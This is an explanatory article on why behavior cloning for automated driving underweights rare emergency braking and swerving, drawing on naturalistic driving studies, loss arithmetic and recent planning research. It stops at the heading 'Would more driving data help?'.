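# Why Behavior Cloning from Human Driving Underrepresents Rare Evasive Maneuvers

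## How a car learns to drive by copying people

Behavior cloning trains a machine to do a task by having it predict what a skilled person did. In automated driving, the training data is a log of the camera images and speed readings that a car recorded on the road, together with what the driver did at each moment. Engineers train a neural network on the log until it can predict roughly what the driver did from the sensor readings. The idea goes back to the late 1980s, when Dean Pomerleau trained a small network called ALVINN to follow a road from camera images. Most learned driving systems still start with some form of behavior cloning.

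A car trained to copy human drivers depends on what its driving logs contain, and human driving is overwhelmingly uneventful. Emergency stops and last-second swerves are rare in the logs. Recoveries from small mistakes are also rare, because good drivers almost never need them, although a clumsy driver would need them all the time.

### The training objective

A policy is the function that maps what the car observes to what it does next. The observation usually includes camera images, the car's speed and some indication of the route. The output is either a direct command to the steering, throttle and brake, or a short planned path that a separate controller follows. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), paths have become the dominant choice, partly because engineers can check a path for collisions before the car follows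 it. For instance, the policy in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) plans about six seconds ahead as 64 points, a tenth of a second apart, each with a position and a heading.

A demonstration is a recorded stretch of expert driving, which engineers cut up into pairs of observation and action. Such pairs are all that behavior cloning requires, as Codevilla, Santana and colleagues pointed out in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, a 2019 study. Training then solves a standard supervised-learning problem:

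$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_{\theta}(o_i),\, a_i\big)$$

Here $o_i$ is the $i$-th recorded observation and $a_i$ is the action the human took at that moment. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is a network with adjustable weights $\theta$, and $\ell$ measures how much two actions differ. The training loss is the average of $\ell$ over all $N$ pairs. The training program computes this average on a batch of pairs, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times.

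The human's action is the only standard of correctness in this expression, which has no term for a collision, a frightened cyclist or where the car ends up. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two paths equally far from the human's, one smooth and the other full of needless hard braking, which a loss based on distance alone scores the same.

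A human demonstration gives the car one acceptable path through a scene but doesn't mark which nearby paths are dangerous. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, searched a library of 16,000 candidate paths for ones that stayed within a meter of the human's path on average but failed an automatic safety evaluation. They found at least one for 85.8% of their training samples.

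### From a logged frame to a moving car

*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) describes a small experiment in which a compact policy was trained in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The final version copied the simulator's autopilot rather than a person, but developers use the same procedure with human logs. The recorder stored a frame 20 times a second. Each frame contained a camera image, a laser scan of the surroundings, the car's motion, a line of points along the lane ahead, and the throttle, brake and steering values. Throttle and brake each range from 0 to 1, and steering ranges from −1 to 1. The policy receives the last five frames, a quarter of a second of driving, and outputs its own throttle, brake and steering values.

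Suppose that in one frame the demonstrator is off the throttle and has the brake at 0.6 with the wheel straight, while the half-trained policy puts out throttle 0.2, brake 0.1 and steering 0.02. Kieto's loss adds half the squared throttle error, half the squared brake error and the full squared steering error (the first two change form for errors above 1, which do not arise here):

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.2)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5)^2 + (0.02)^2 \approx 0.145$$

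Nearly all of that comes from the missing brake pressure, so the weight update moves the policy toward braking in similar scenes. After ten passes through the data, Kieto measured an average loss of about 0.0015 on moments held back from training. The steering predictions were off by 0.013 on average.

The policy then drives in the simulator. At each step, the newest frame enters the five-frame buffer, the policy outputs its three numbers, and the simulator applies them and moves the world forward by a twentieth of a second. The resulting view becomes the next input. A minute of driving takes 1,200 decisions, and each one helps determine the situation the policy faces next.

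### Two ways to test it

The steering error of 0.013 comes from an open-loop test, which compares the policy's predictions with a recording. A bad prediction worsens the score slightly but doesn't affect the next frame, which still comes from the demonstrator's drive. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives the car, and its actions affect what it encounters next. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a post by the driverless-taxi company, likens replayed data to stepping into a video, where the traffic moves but doesn't react to you.

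Open-loop tests are easy to run, and other teams can repeat them exactly on real data. But they cannot measure whether a policy recovers from its own mistakes, as Guan and colleagues note. They can also penalize a good decision for differing from the logged path, which is only what one driver happened to do. Closed-loop tests avoid both problems, but they require either a real car on a real road or a simulator, whose images and traffic never quite match the real ones. Some benchmarks fall between the two. NAVSIM, which many research groups in this field use, scores a planned path on real recordings for collisions, progress and comfort, but the traffic does not respond fully to the policy's choices.

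### Why developers copy people, and what they add

Copying human drivers is attractive mostly for practical reasons. Human-driven cars produce logs during ordinary trips, and every frame comes with the driver's action, so nobody has to label anything by hand. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), a post by the research group KE:SAI, describes a policy trained on about 1,800 hours of public recordings in less than a day, on one machine with eight graphics processors. According to the same post, NVIDIA's openly released Alpamayo 1 model used 80,000 hours of training data.

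Cloning also spares developers from defining good driving. The main alternative, reinforcement learning, has the policy try actions and strengthens those that earn a high reward, a numerical score for outcomes. A reward for driving must combine safety, comfort, progress and traffic law into one number, and if developers weight these goals poorly, the car learns to drive strangely because doing so raises its score. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adds that reinforcement learning often needs millions of interactions before the policy settles, which would be costly and unsafe on public roads. Cloning needs no dangerous practice, because the policy learns from recordings of human driving, such as a driver passing a child on a bicycle.

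Guan and colleagues report that imitation was still the dominant source of supervision in mid-2026. Few developers rely on it alone, though. Yang and colleagues describe a two-stage process in which imitation builds basic competence and a second stage refines it using a stronger teacher policy, comparisons between better and worse paths, or rewards. Xu and colleagues call imitation a "policy bootstrapper". NVIDIA trained *Alpamayo-R1* in two stages as well, first on demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning, reasoning that imitation-trained systems stay brittle in rare, safety-critical situations where examples are few.

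Waymo has moved in the same direction. It says in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that it once relied heavily on manual driving data and that its fully autonomous mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage. It trains its driving software with reinforcement learning in simulation, and a separate onboard layer checks the paths the software proposes. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the resulting behavior still comes from human demonstrations.

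Some systems are exceptions, using either imitation alone or no imitation of people. KE:SAI's policy learns only by imitating human driving, and KE:SAI scored it higher than Alpamayo 1 and its successor, 1.5, in the driving simulator AlpaSim. Wang (2026), in *DriveZero*, built a camera-based planner without using any human path as a training target. Its teacher policy practiced in simulated worlds, though Wang made those worlds from real driving logs. Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, in *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, used no logs and trained their agents by having them drive among copies of themselves on simulated maps. Human demonstrations are therefore very convenient but no longer necessary.

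### Evasive maneuvers and recoveries

Codevilla and colleagues observed that most real-world driving consists of either a few simple behaviors or a long tail of complicated reactions to rare events. The tail behaviors missing from the data fall into two kinds that need separate treatment, as two examples show.

A car travels at 36 km/h, or 10 meters per second, along a street of parked vans. A pedestrian steps out 15 meters ahead. Hard braking, at 8 meters per second squared, stops the car in a little over 6 meters, so the driver has nearly 9 meters, or about 0.9 seconds, to notice and react. This stop is an evasive maneuver, meaning sudden braking, steering or acceleration to avoid an imminent collision, usually one created by another road user. Driving logs contain few such stops because drivers seldom need to make them.

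If the same car is on an empty road but points one degree away from the direction of its lane, it drifts sideways by 17 centimeters every second and is half a meter from the lane center after about three seconds. It needs only a gentle turn of the wheel and has time to make it. This is a recovery, a return to normal driving after the car's own error. People wander a little within their lanes, so the logs contain many tiny corrections, but an attentive driver has usually corrected the angle long before the car is half a meter off center. A cloned policy that drifts that far is therefore under covariate shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those that arise when the policy drives. Yang and colleagues use nearly the same example, in which the drift grows until the car leaves the drivable area.

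A policy that made no errors would never need to recover from them, but it would still need to make emergency stops, because a pedestrian can step out no matter how well the car is driving.

The recovery and the emergency stop therefore need different remedies. To teach the recovery, engineers can take an ordinary logged scene, shift the car half a meter sideways in the data and add a path back to the center, leaving everything else unchanged. The training data for the planner ChauffeurNet included similar examples. Shifting the car does not create the hazard needed to teach an emergency stop, such as a pedestrian in its path, so somebody has to find, stage or simulate one. They must then supply either a good response or a reward that leads the policy to one.

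Covariate shift and the underrepresentation of rare events can overlap. A policy that follows a truck too closely may need an emergency stop when the truck brakes, partly through its own fault. Researchers don't always separate the two problems. Zhang and colleagues group scarce "safety-critical failures and recovery interactions" together, whereas Xu and colleagues list covariate shift and the underrepresentation of rare events as separate limits of imitation. Listing them separately is more useful, because good results on one may be no evidence of progress on the other.

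In Kieto's experiment, for example, the finished policy drove for hours in closed loop without a collision, on both training routes and new ones, but there were no other vehicles or pedestrians on the road. Kieto also saw the policy recover from large deviations but did not measure how reliably it did so. The demonstrations had helped a little with this, because each began up to a quarter of a meter off center and up to three degrees askew. Braking of any kind appeared in 2% of the training samples.

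Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested the pedestrian case directly in *ReactBench-AD*. They edited real camera recordings so that a pedestrian stood in the car's path, or walked into it, at a point the car would reach within half a second to two seconds. They compared six current driving models' plans for the edited and original scenes. Showing four of the models a crossing pedestrian raised their share of safe plans by less than one percentage point at every distance. The other two, both from NVIDIA's Alpamayo family, gained about 35 points when the pedestrian was two seconds away and the recordings were like those they had trained on. Even in the best pedestrian case, 62% of the plans remained unsafe.

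Poor perception does not fully explain these failures. The Alpamayo models write out their reasoning before they plan, and that text generally mentioned the pedestrian even when the plan continued straight ahead. Theodoridis and colleagues conclude that the models often recognize a hazard but lack the behavior to act on it, as one would expect if their training data rarely included hard braking. The test evaluates single plans rather than a continuous drive, so a car that replans several times a second might still brake a moment later. That could be soon enough if the car had two seconds to react, but almost certainly not if it had half a second.

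## How rarely human drivers take evasive action, and how well

Drivers don't report near misses to the police, so official statistics can't show how often they brake or swerve just in time. The best figures come from naturalistic driving studies, in which researchers fit volunteers' cars with cameras and sensors and record their everyday trips for months. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute ran the first large study of this kind and later analyzed the emergencies in the largest one.

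### Two records of everyday driving

*The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006) followed 100 cars in northern Virginia and the Washington, DC, area for 12 or 13 months each. Participants owned 78 of the cars, and the researchers lent out the other 22. The 241 drivers received no special instructions and drove without an experimenter in the car.

Whenever the sensors registered a violent event, such as braking at 0.76 g (1 g is 9.8 meters per second squared), software saved the surrounding 90 seconds. Trained analysts then watched the video to decide what had happened. They counted a crash if the car touched anything at any speed with a measurable transfer of energy. This definition is broad. Of the 82 crashes, 49 were gentle contacts, such as running over a curb, and only 15 were reported to the police. A near-crash was any situation that required "a rapid,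 evasive maneuver" to avoid a crash, meaning braking, steering or acceleration close to the vehicle's limits. Analysts used a deceleration of at least 0.5 g as a guideline. The maneuver could come from the participant's car, another vehicle, a pedestrian, a cyclist or an animal.

The second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016) describes about 3,400 drivers at six American sites between 2010 and 2013. It also counts unplanned departures from the road as crashes. A near-crash must meet four conditions: the car touched nothing and stayed on the road, the driver had not planned the maneuver, a crash would have followed without the maneuver, and the maneuver had to be quick given the time left.

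Official sources disagree about how far the SHRP 2 participants drove. The Transportation Research Board's *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?* puts the total at about 35 million miles, as do Friedrich, Elias and Hunter (2017) in *Crashing Left vs. Right*. The Federal Highway Administration's *SHRP2 Safety Fact Sheet* gives 49.5 million.

| | 100-Car | SHRP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 100 | 3,358 |
| Miles | about 2 million | 35 million or 49.5 million |
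| Hours | 43,000 to 47,000 | more than 1 million |
| Crashes | 82 | 1,549 |
| Near-crashes | 761 | 2,705 |
| Miles per near-crash | about 2,600 | 13,000 to 18,000 |
| Hours per near-crash | 57 to 62 | at least 370 |

The near-crash rate in SHRP 2 is at least five times lower, probably more because of how researchers searched for near-crashes than because of how people drove. Hankey and colleagues ran a dozen automatic filters over 5.5 million trip files and had analysts check the most violent moments first, because their main aim was to find crashes. Their general braking filter excluded braking gentler than 0.65 g. The researchers expect that many near-crashes in the data remain unfound, so the SHRP 2 rate is a lower bound.

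The 100-Car rate is the better estimate, although it comes from one metropolitan area and half of the drivers were under 35. Its mileage is also uncertain, because Dingus and colleagues give 2,025,000 miles in their table of totals but 1.4 million in a later passage. The smaller number fits much better with the table's average speed of 29 miles per hour. At 1.4 million miles, a near-crash happened about every 1,800 miles. The rate per hour doesn't depend on mileage, and it is more useful for a driving log, which contains a fixed number of frames per second.

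### Twenty-five emergencies in 60 days

Suppose that a developer has 60 days of continuous driving, or 1,440 hours, which is about the size of the dataset behind the planner ChauffeurNet. Sampled five times a second, this gives some 26 million training examples. Suppose also that each near-crash lasts three seconds from the first evasive action to the end of the danger. The three seconds are an assumption, not a measurement. At one near-crash every 57 hours:

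$$\frac{1{,}440}{57} \approx 25 \text{ near-crashes}$$

$$25.3 \times 3\ \text{seconds} \times 5\ \text{examples per second} \approx 380 \text{ examples}$$

$$\frac{380}{26{,}000{,}000} \approx 15 \text{ per million}$$

Recording more frames per second wouldn't change the last figure, because the sampling rate cancels out. If a near-crash lasted six seconds instead of three, the share would double to 30 per million. At the SHRP 2 rate, the 60 days would contain only about four near-crashes.

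A bigger log contains more emergencies, but in the same proportion. At the 100-Car rate, the 1,800 hours used to train KE:SAI's policy would include about 32 near-crashes, and the 80,000 hours used to train NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 would include about 1,400.

A developer's log may well contain fewer near-crashes. They are very unevenly spread across drivers: 17% of the main participants in the 100-Car study had none, while one had 56, about 7% of the total, in under 20,000 miles. Crashes and near-crashes involving inattention were up to four times as frequent among drivers aged 18 to 20 as among some of the older groups. A company that records attentive, experienced drivers therefore leaves out many of the drivers who have near-crashes. Careful drivers also keep longer gaps, so they often need only ordinary braking when the car ahead stops suddenly.

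A team that wants its policy to copy good driving may lose more examples by discarding segments with harsh braking or abrupt steering, since some of those segments are emergency stops. The 25 near-crashes also include cases in which somebody else got out of the way, so not all of them are demonstrations of evasive driving.

Developers can also search their logs for emergencies and keep all of them, but hard braking alone is a poor way to identify them. Only 22% of the moments that the SHRP 2 braking filter flagged involved a real conflict. Dingus and colleagues tried a rule based on the distance to the vehicle ahead and the speed at which the gap was closing. It caught 224 of 301 real conflicts but also flagged 1,272 harmless events. When they added a requirement of braking above 0.5 g, the false alarms fell to 71, but the rule caught only 156 of the real conflicts. They concluded that a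 person had to check the video, which a trained analyst could do at about 50 events an hour. Software that interprets video should make this much less work today, but it can only find emergencies that the cars encountered.

### Why the count understates the problem

Twenty-five examples may be too few because emergencies differ. The 100-Car analysts sorted conflicts into about 20 types, among them an oncoming vehicle, a merging vehicle, a pedestrian, an animal and an object in the road, and some types are far more common than others. In one part of their analysis, Dingus and colleagues counted 268 near-crashes with a vehicle ahead. The lead vehicle was slowing down in 148 of these and moving steadily at a lower speed in only 5. A log with 25 near-crashes would probably contain several of the first kind and none of the second.

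The danger also comes from different directions. In the SHRP 2 near-crashes that Friedrich and colleagues tabulated, the other party was in front of the car in 44% of cases, to the right in 26%, and to the left in 26%. Speed, road surface, and whether the next lane is free also affect what the driver should do, so two near-crashes of the same type can require different maneuvers.

At the 100-Car rate, a kind of emergency that makes up one in a hundred near-crashes occurs once in 5,700 hours of driving. Collecting a hundred examples of it would take 570,000 hours, about seven times the Alpamayo 1 training set.

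Henry Liu and Shuo Feng call this problem the "curse of rarity" in *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). They argue that a driving scene has so many variables, including the position and speed of every road user, that even ordinary traffic takes a lot of data to cover. They add that safety-critical events make up a tiny part of the space of possible scenes, so almost all newly recorded driving carries little information about them. Zeng and Dong (2026) likewise observe in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* that such events remain sparse even though driving logs have become very large.

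The severity of the curse depends on how well a policy can transfer what it learns. If a policy that learned to brake hard for stopping cars could also do so for pedestrians, it would need far fewer examples than the arithmetic above suggests. The pedestrian tests by Theodoridis and colleagues are not encouraging, but they didn't compare models trained on different numbers of emergencies, so they can't show how much transfer would improve with more data.

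### What drivers do when a conflict begins

The recorded emergencies also vary in quality as examples to learn from. In *Analysis of factors affecting crash under risk scenarios*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023) analyzed the 760 near-crashes and 68 crashes in the 100-Car records that had complete information. Drivers braked in 673 of these 828 events (81%). Averaged driver by driver, they steered in 7.6% of events, accelerated in 1% and did nothing in 9.3%. Doing nothing wasn't always a failure, because the other party sometimes resolved the conflict. At these rates, a log of 25 near-crashes would contain about 20 cases of braking and perhaps two of steering.

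Dingus and colleagues found that in 65% of near-crashes and almost 80% of crashes, the driver looked away from the road ahead just before the conflict began. Following too closely was seldom the main problem in crashes with a vehicle ahead, since in 86% of them the driver was more than two seconds behind that vehicle when the conflict began.

This matters for cloning because the car's forward camera records the hazard whether or not the driver sees it. If a driver looks up one and a half seconds late, a log sampled five times a second gains seven or eight examples in which the hazard is visible and the driver carries on. Unless the developer also tracks the driver's eyes, these examples look like deliberate decisions not to brake.

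Drivers who are watching the road also need time to react. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated driver that reproduces much of this delay. The work was a collaboration between Delft University of Technology and Waymo, and *Nature Communications* published it in June 2026. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to keep its observations close to what it expects and prefers. A driver expects to make progress in the lane and prefers not to hit anything.

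The simulated driver estimates another vehicle's distance and speed from the size of its image and how fast that image grows. It detects no change if the growth is below a certain rate. It then predicts many possible paths for the other vehicle, favoring those that obey the rules of the road. At every step it measures how badly its current plan fits these predictions and adds the mismatch to a running total. It looks for an entirely new plan only when the total passes a threshold, and it can compare only a limited number of plans. Moving the foot from the gas to the brake takes another 0.2 seconds.

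In one simulation, two cars travel at 15 meters per second, 1.5 seconds apart, and the one in front brakes hard. The simulated driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough evidence to change plan, and 0.2 seconds to switch pedals, so it starts to slow down after 1.4 seconds. Over 896 such runs with different speeds and gaps, its response times closely matched an earlier pooled analysis of human braking, in which drivers responded later when the initial gap was longer. At the shortest gaps, the simulated driver needed about a second to respond. It mostly braked at low speeds and tended to swerve at higher speeds, often braking as well.

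If a pedestrian stepped out 15 meters ahead of a car traveling at 36 km/h, a driver who took one second to respond would brake too late. The car would cover 10 meters before the brakes came on and would still be moving at about 16 km/h when it reached the pedestrian. A policy that perfectly copied an attentive human's timing would have the same collision.

### When most people crash

Schumann and colleagues also compared their simulated driver with people in two driving simulator experiments. In the first, at the University of Leeds, an oncoming car suddenly steered toward the participant's lane. The experimenters varied the car's angle and recorded 21 or 22 human responses at each one. When the car cut across steeply, most people escaped by steering toward the opposite lane, which the car had just left. When it came only partly into their lane, they typically steered toward the shoulder.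 At the angle in between, the car headed straight for them, and most crashed.

The participants typically began braking or steering 3.5 to 4.5 seconds after the other car began to move over. They may have waited because they couldn't tell whether it would continue or turn back. The simulated driver behaved similarly and crashed in 82% of runs at the middle angle. Letting it compare ten times as many plans reduced that rate to 52%, so limited planning explains only part of the failure.

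The other experiment took place in Guelph, Canada. A car approaching from the right turned into the participant's lane without yielding, either from a standstill at the stop line or without stopping. There were 26 first responses to each version. People usually avoided the car that started from a standstill but often hit the one that didn't stop, and about a tenth of the people in that second version crashed without any noticeable reaction. The researchers had adjusted their model by hand to fit the two earlier scenarios but left it unchanged for this one. The model's median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human ones.

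Recordings like these would be awkward to train on. Most demonstrations of the middle angle end in a collision, so removing the collisions would leave few examples. The other two angles call for steering in opposite directions, although the scenes look much the same at first. The samples are small and nobody was in real danger, so the exact crash rates may not carry over to the road, but drivers there surely also struggle to choose an escape route while the other car's path is still uncertain.

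Part of the human delay is a tradeoff, in which drivers accept slower reactions in rare conflicts so that they can drive normally the rest of the time. When Schumann and colleagues removed the expectation that others follow the rules, the simulated driver reacted earlier at the intersection and avoided nearly every crash. In normal traffic, the same change made it unrealistically cautious, because any car in the next lane might swerve. In the oncoming-car scenario, removing the uncertainty from its predictions prevented all the crashes, but only because the other car stayed on its path. If that car had turned back into its own lane, an early swerve could have caused a collision.

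### An automated car against an attentive human

Waymo uses simulated humans of this kind as a benchmark for its own cars. The older one, NIEON (a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict), mainly models when a person would react. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), its response times come from a distribution fitted to people who had their eyes on the road when the conflict arose. The newer one is the active-inference model, which Waymo calls its Reference Driver, or ReD. It also models whether a person would brake, swerve or do both, and how that decision can change as the situation develops.

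Kusano (2026) describes how Waymo uses NIEON in its Collision Avoidance Testing, which covers conflicts that other road users start and that require urgent evasive action. Engineers collect scenarios from human driving data, their own road tests and expert knowledge of where the cars will operate, and run them all in simulation. The system passes if its record of collisions and serious injuries compares well with NIEON's in the same scenarios. Waymo has used the method for its driverless service in Phoenix and San Francisco. Every scenario in the test set is a conflict, so the method avoids the problem that emergencies are rare in ordinary driving.

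Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, made the comparison with real fatal crashes. They reconstructed crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated 16 conflicts with either the Waymo system or NIEON in the place of the driver who had to respond. The results were:

| | Waymo system | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
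| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The difference in prevented collisions is only two cases, too few to establish much. The injury result is more consistent, since the Waymo system had the lower risk in every simulated event. The researchers were assessing their own company's product, but they chose a demanding benchmark because, as they point out, no human driver is always attentive and always performs at the same level.

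The deployed system in these results was not trained purely by behavior cloning, so the comparison can't show how much of its performance came from copying people.

The 16 original conflicts were sampled because each ended in a fatal crash. NIEON, a simulated driver with human reaction times and constant attention, avoided a crash in ten of them. Attentive people can evidently respond much better than the drivers in crash records did, but a developer who wants to clone that response must first find recordings of it.

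## How the training loss weighs rare maneuvers

A policy can fail to brake even when its training data contains emergency stops. Behavior cloning minimizes the average loss over all recorded frames, so a situation that makes up a tiny share of them usually has little influence on training.

### Frequency times disagreement

Let $p$ be the share of training examples that call for an evasive maneuver. The training loss then splits into a common part and a rare part:

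$$L = (1-p)\,L_{\text{common}} + p\,L_{\text{rare}}$$

$L_{\text{common}}$ is the average disagreement with the driver in ordinary driving, and $L_{\text{rare}}$ is the average disagreement in emergencies. In the 60-day log described earlier, $p$ is about 15 per million. Suppose that the driver braked at 8 meters per second squared in each of those frames and that the policy never brakes. If the loss is the squared error in acceleration, the missed stops add

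$$15 \times 10^{-6} \times 8^2 \approx 0.001$$

An error of 0.03 m/s² throughout ordinary driving adds about 0.03², or 0.0009, to the loss. No passenger would notice an error that small, but removing it lowers the loss about as much as learning every emergency stop in the log.

Squaring at least magnifies large errors. With absolute error, which grows in proportion to the disagreement, the missed stops add only 0.00012. Codevilla and colleagues chose absolute error for their 2019 policy because it tracks driving performance better than squared error, but it gives rare, large errors less weight.

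The same proportions hold during training. At 15 emergency frames per million, a training program that draws 512 examples at a time encounters one about once in 130 batches. *RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) points out that if hard braking fills 2% of frames, it contributes a similarly small share of the gradient, the signal that adjusts the network's weights, although a missed brake is far worse than slightly imperfect cruising. The paper adds that the usual open-loop scores, which average the distance between planned and recorded paths, also hide this failure.

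The loss has no term for harm, so a dangerous shortfall in braking can receive the same penalty as a harmless one. Suppose a driver brakes at 8 m/s² from 36 km/h and the policy brakes at 6. The squared error is 4 wherever the pedestrian stands. If the pedestrian is 15 meters away when braking begins, the policy's car stops safely in 8.3 meters. If the distance is 7 meters, the driver stops just in time, but the policy's car hits the pedestrian at about 14 km/h. Squared error is also symmetrical, so it penalizes slamming on the brakes for no reason as much as failing to brake in an emergency.

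A developer who wanted to minimize expected harm would keep the frequencies and replace the disagreements:

$$H = (1-p)\,H_{\text{common}} + p\,H_{\text{rare}}$$

An acceleration error of 0.03 m/s² adds almost nothing to $H_{\text{common}}$, while $H_{\text{rare}}$ includes harm to people struck by the car. The second term can therefore dominate even when $p$ is tiny. But a demonstration doesn't record what would have happened if the driver had not braked, so the estimate of harm has to come from another source, such as a simulator or a reward.

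### When similar scenes call for different actions

The calculation so far assumes that the policy can distinguish an emergency from ordinary driving. Often it can't do so reliably. Consider a set of scenes that look the same to the network, and suppose that drivers braked at 8 m/s² in 1% of them and didn't brake in the rest. The policy has to give one answer, $a$, for the whole set. Its average squared error is

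$$0.01\,(8-a)^2 + 0.99\,a^2$$

which is smallest at $a = 0.08$, the average of what the drivers did. At that deceleration, a car traveling at 36 km/h needs 625 meters to stop. Absolute error is smallest at the median, which is no braking at all.

With a probabilistic loss, the policy assigns a probability to every possible action, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what the driver actually did. If 1% of drivers brake hard in a given situation, the loss is lowest when the policy gives hard braking a 1% probability. But the car has to choose one action, and if it always takes the most likely one, it never brakes hard in that situation.

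Averaging can also produce a bad maneuver when every demonstration was good. If half of the drivers swerved left around an obstacle and half swerved right, squared error favors steering between them, straight into the obstacle. Something close to this split occurred in simulator experiments by Schumann and colleagues, where a small difference in an oncoming car's angle changed which way most people steered. KE:SAI describes the same problem at forks in the road, where a policy trained with a regression loss and given no route averages the possible paths and heads between the lanes.

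### Outputs that can represent several actions

Most recent policies avoid this kind of averaging. A mixture output gives several candidate actions, each with a probability. Diffusion and flow-matching planners use a series of learned steps to turn random noise into a path, so different noise can lead to different paths. KE:SAI uses flow matching because it can in principle learn every branch of a fork and then commit to one.

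That solves the swerving problem, since either side is acceptable and only the middle is fatal. It doesn't solve the problem of the 1% who braked, because the result also depends on how the car selects among its candidate paths. The policy in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, predicts several paths and executes the one with the highest confidence, so it would not brake if braking had a 1% chance.

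In Waymo's closed-loop tests for *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), the policy sampled 128 possible paths and chose the one closest, on average, to all the others, with an adjustment that favored progress along the route. If 1% of paths brake hard, a set of 128 contains about 1.3 of them on average, and more than a quarter of sets contain none. A lone braking path is far from the other 127, so the rule discards it, and the adjustment for progress also counts against it.

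Picking a path at random would be no better. A policy that picked one ten times a second, with a 1% chance of braking each time, would brake briefly about every ten seconds on an empty street. With a pedestrian ahead, it would still keep going in 99 out of 100 decisions.

The learned 1% would be useful if the car could combine it with the harm of a collision and of a needless stop, but imitation can supply only the probability. Braking is the better choice whenever a collision is more than 99 times as bad as a needless stop, because a 1% chance of the collision is then worse than a 99% chance of the stop. That is surely the case for a collision with a pedestrian, even allowing for the risk that a car behind runs into the one that stops.

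### When rarity makes no difference

The argument from frequency has a limit, which people who complain about the average loss sometimes overlook. Write the loss as a sum over situations $s$, each with its own frequency:

$$L(\pi) = \sum_s p(s)\,\ell_s\big(\pi(s)\big)$$

If the policy can choose its action in each situation independently, the best action in $s$ is the one that minimizes $\ell_s$. Multiplying $\ell_s$ by a positive weight, even one millionth, doesn't change which action minimizes it. A policy that can tell situations apart, with enough data, capacity and training, therefore brakes correctly even in the rarest ones.

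Rarity matters in practice because real policies don't meet these conditions. Twenty-five near-crashes aren't enough to determine the right response to every emergency. Training also has to stop at some point. Codevilla and colleagues, for example, stopped when the average error on held-out driving had risen at three checks, but that average is a poor measure of error in emergencies.

The network's capacity also matters, because every situation shares the same weights, and a small network may improve on common driving at the expense of the rest. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) report results that fit this explanation in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They trained a policy at NVIDIA on up to 8,192 hours of driving, of which 91.8% was lane keeping and only 3% lane changes. With an image-processing part about twice as large, the network needed 64% less data to match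 the smaller network's best accuracy in lane keeping. It needed 78% less to do so in lane changes, which were the rarest of the three maneuvers and gained the most. However, lane changes are planned, and the study did not measure emergency stops.

### Hazards that the driver saw and the sensors missed

No amount of data or capacity helps if the cause of the braking isn't in the recording. A driver may brake after hearing a horn, but a car without a microphone doesn't record it. In the log, the scene before that stop looks like hundreds of others in which nobody braked, so the policy again averages the drivers' actions across all of them.

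An imitation gap is a difference between what the expert and the learner can observe. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a car that must drive in fog after learning from a car that drove in clear weather. The expert could see far ahead and drove quickly. The learner ought to slow down, but no demonstration shows that, because the expert never needed to. The best policy for the learner's sensors therefore differs from the expert's, so it is a mistake for the learner to imitate the expert perfectly.

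They first demonstrated the gap in a maze of 13 by 13 squares. The expert knew where the goal was and went straight there, while the learner could see the goal only when it was close. Cloning never taught the learner to search, and the learner performed well below the best policy possible with its limited view. Cloning worked when the expert and learner had the same view, whether full or limited.

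Their driving tests used Waymax, a simulator that replays real traffic recorded by Waymo. They trained policies to imitate human drivers, giving some the full recorded scene and others a restricted version, such as one with only objects within 4 meters or one in which vehicles vanished at random 70% of the time. They then trained each policy again with a small penalty for collisions and for leaving the road.

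| | Collisions, cloning only | Collisions, with penalty | Off-road, cloning only | Off-road, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full scene | 22.2% | 21.2% | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| 4-meter circle | 24.3% | 24.3% | 7.2% | 4.3% |
| 4-meter forward cone | 25.2% | 24.7% | 8.3% | 7.0% |
| Vehicles hidden at random | 23.0% | 21.7% | 8.0% | 6.9% |

Each figure is the share of test scenarios in which the event occurred at least once. Grislain and colleagues interpret the improvement as evidence of an imitation gap, and argue that even the full scene lacks things a human perceives, such as traffic sounds. The maze results support their argument better than the driving results do. In driving, the penalty helped the policy that saw the full scene about as much as it helped most of the policies with restricted views, and cloning alone went off the road slightly less often with a 4-meter view than with the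 full scene. The penalty may have helped by adding information about harm, which cloning lacks regardless of what the sensors record. It also trained the policy on its own driving as well as the human's.

The restricted policies learned at least one response that seems right for poor sensors. With the penalty, they braked heavily when a vehicle or the edge of the road came into view, whereas the human drivers had seen it earlier and slowed smoothly.

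### Would more driving data help?

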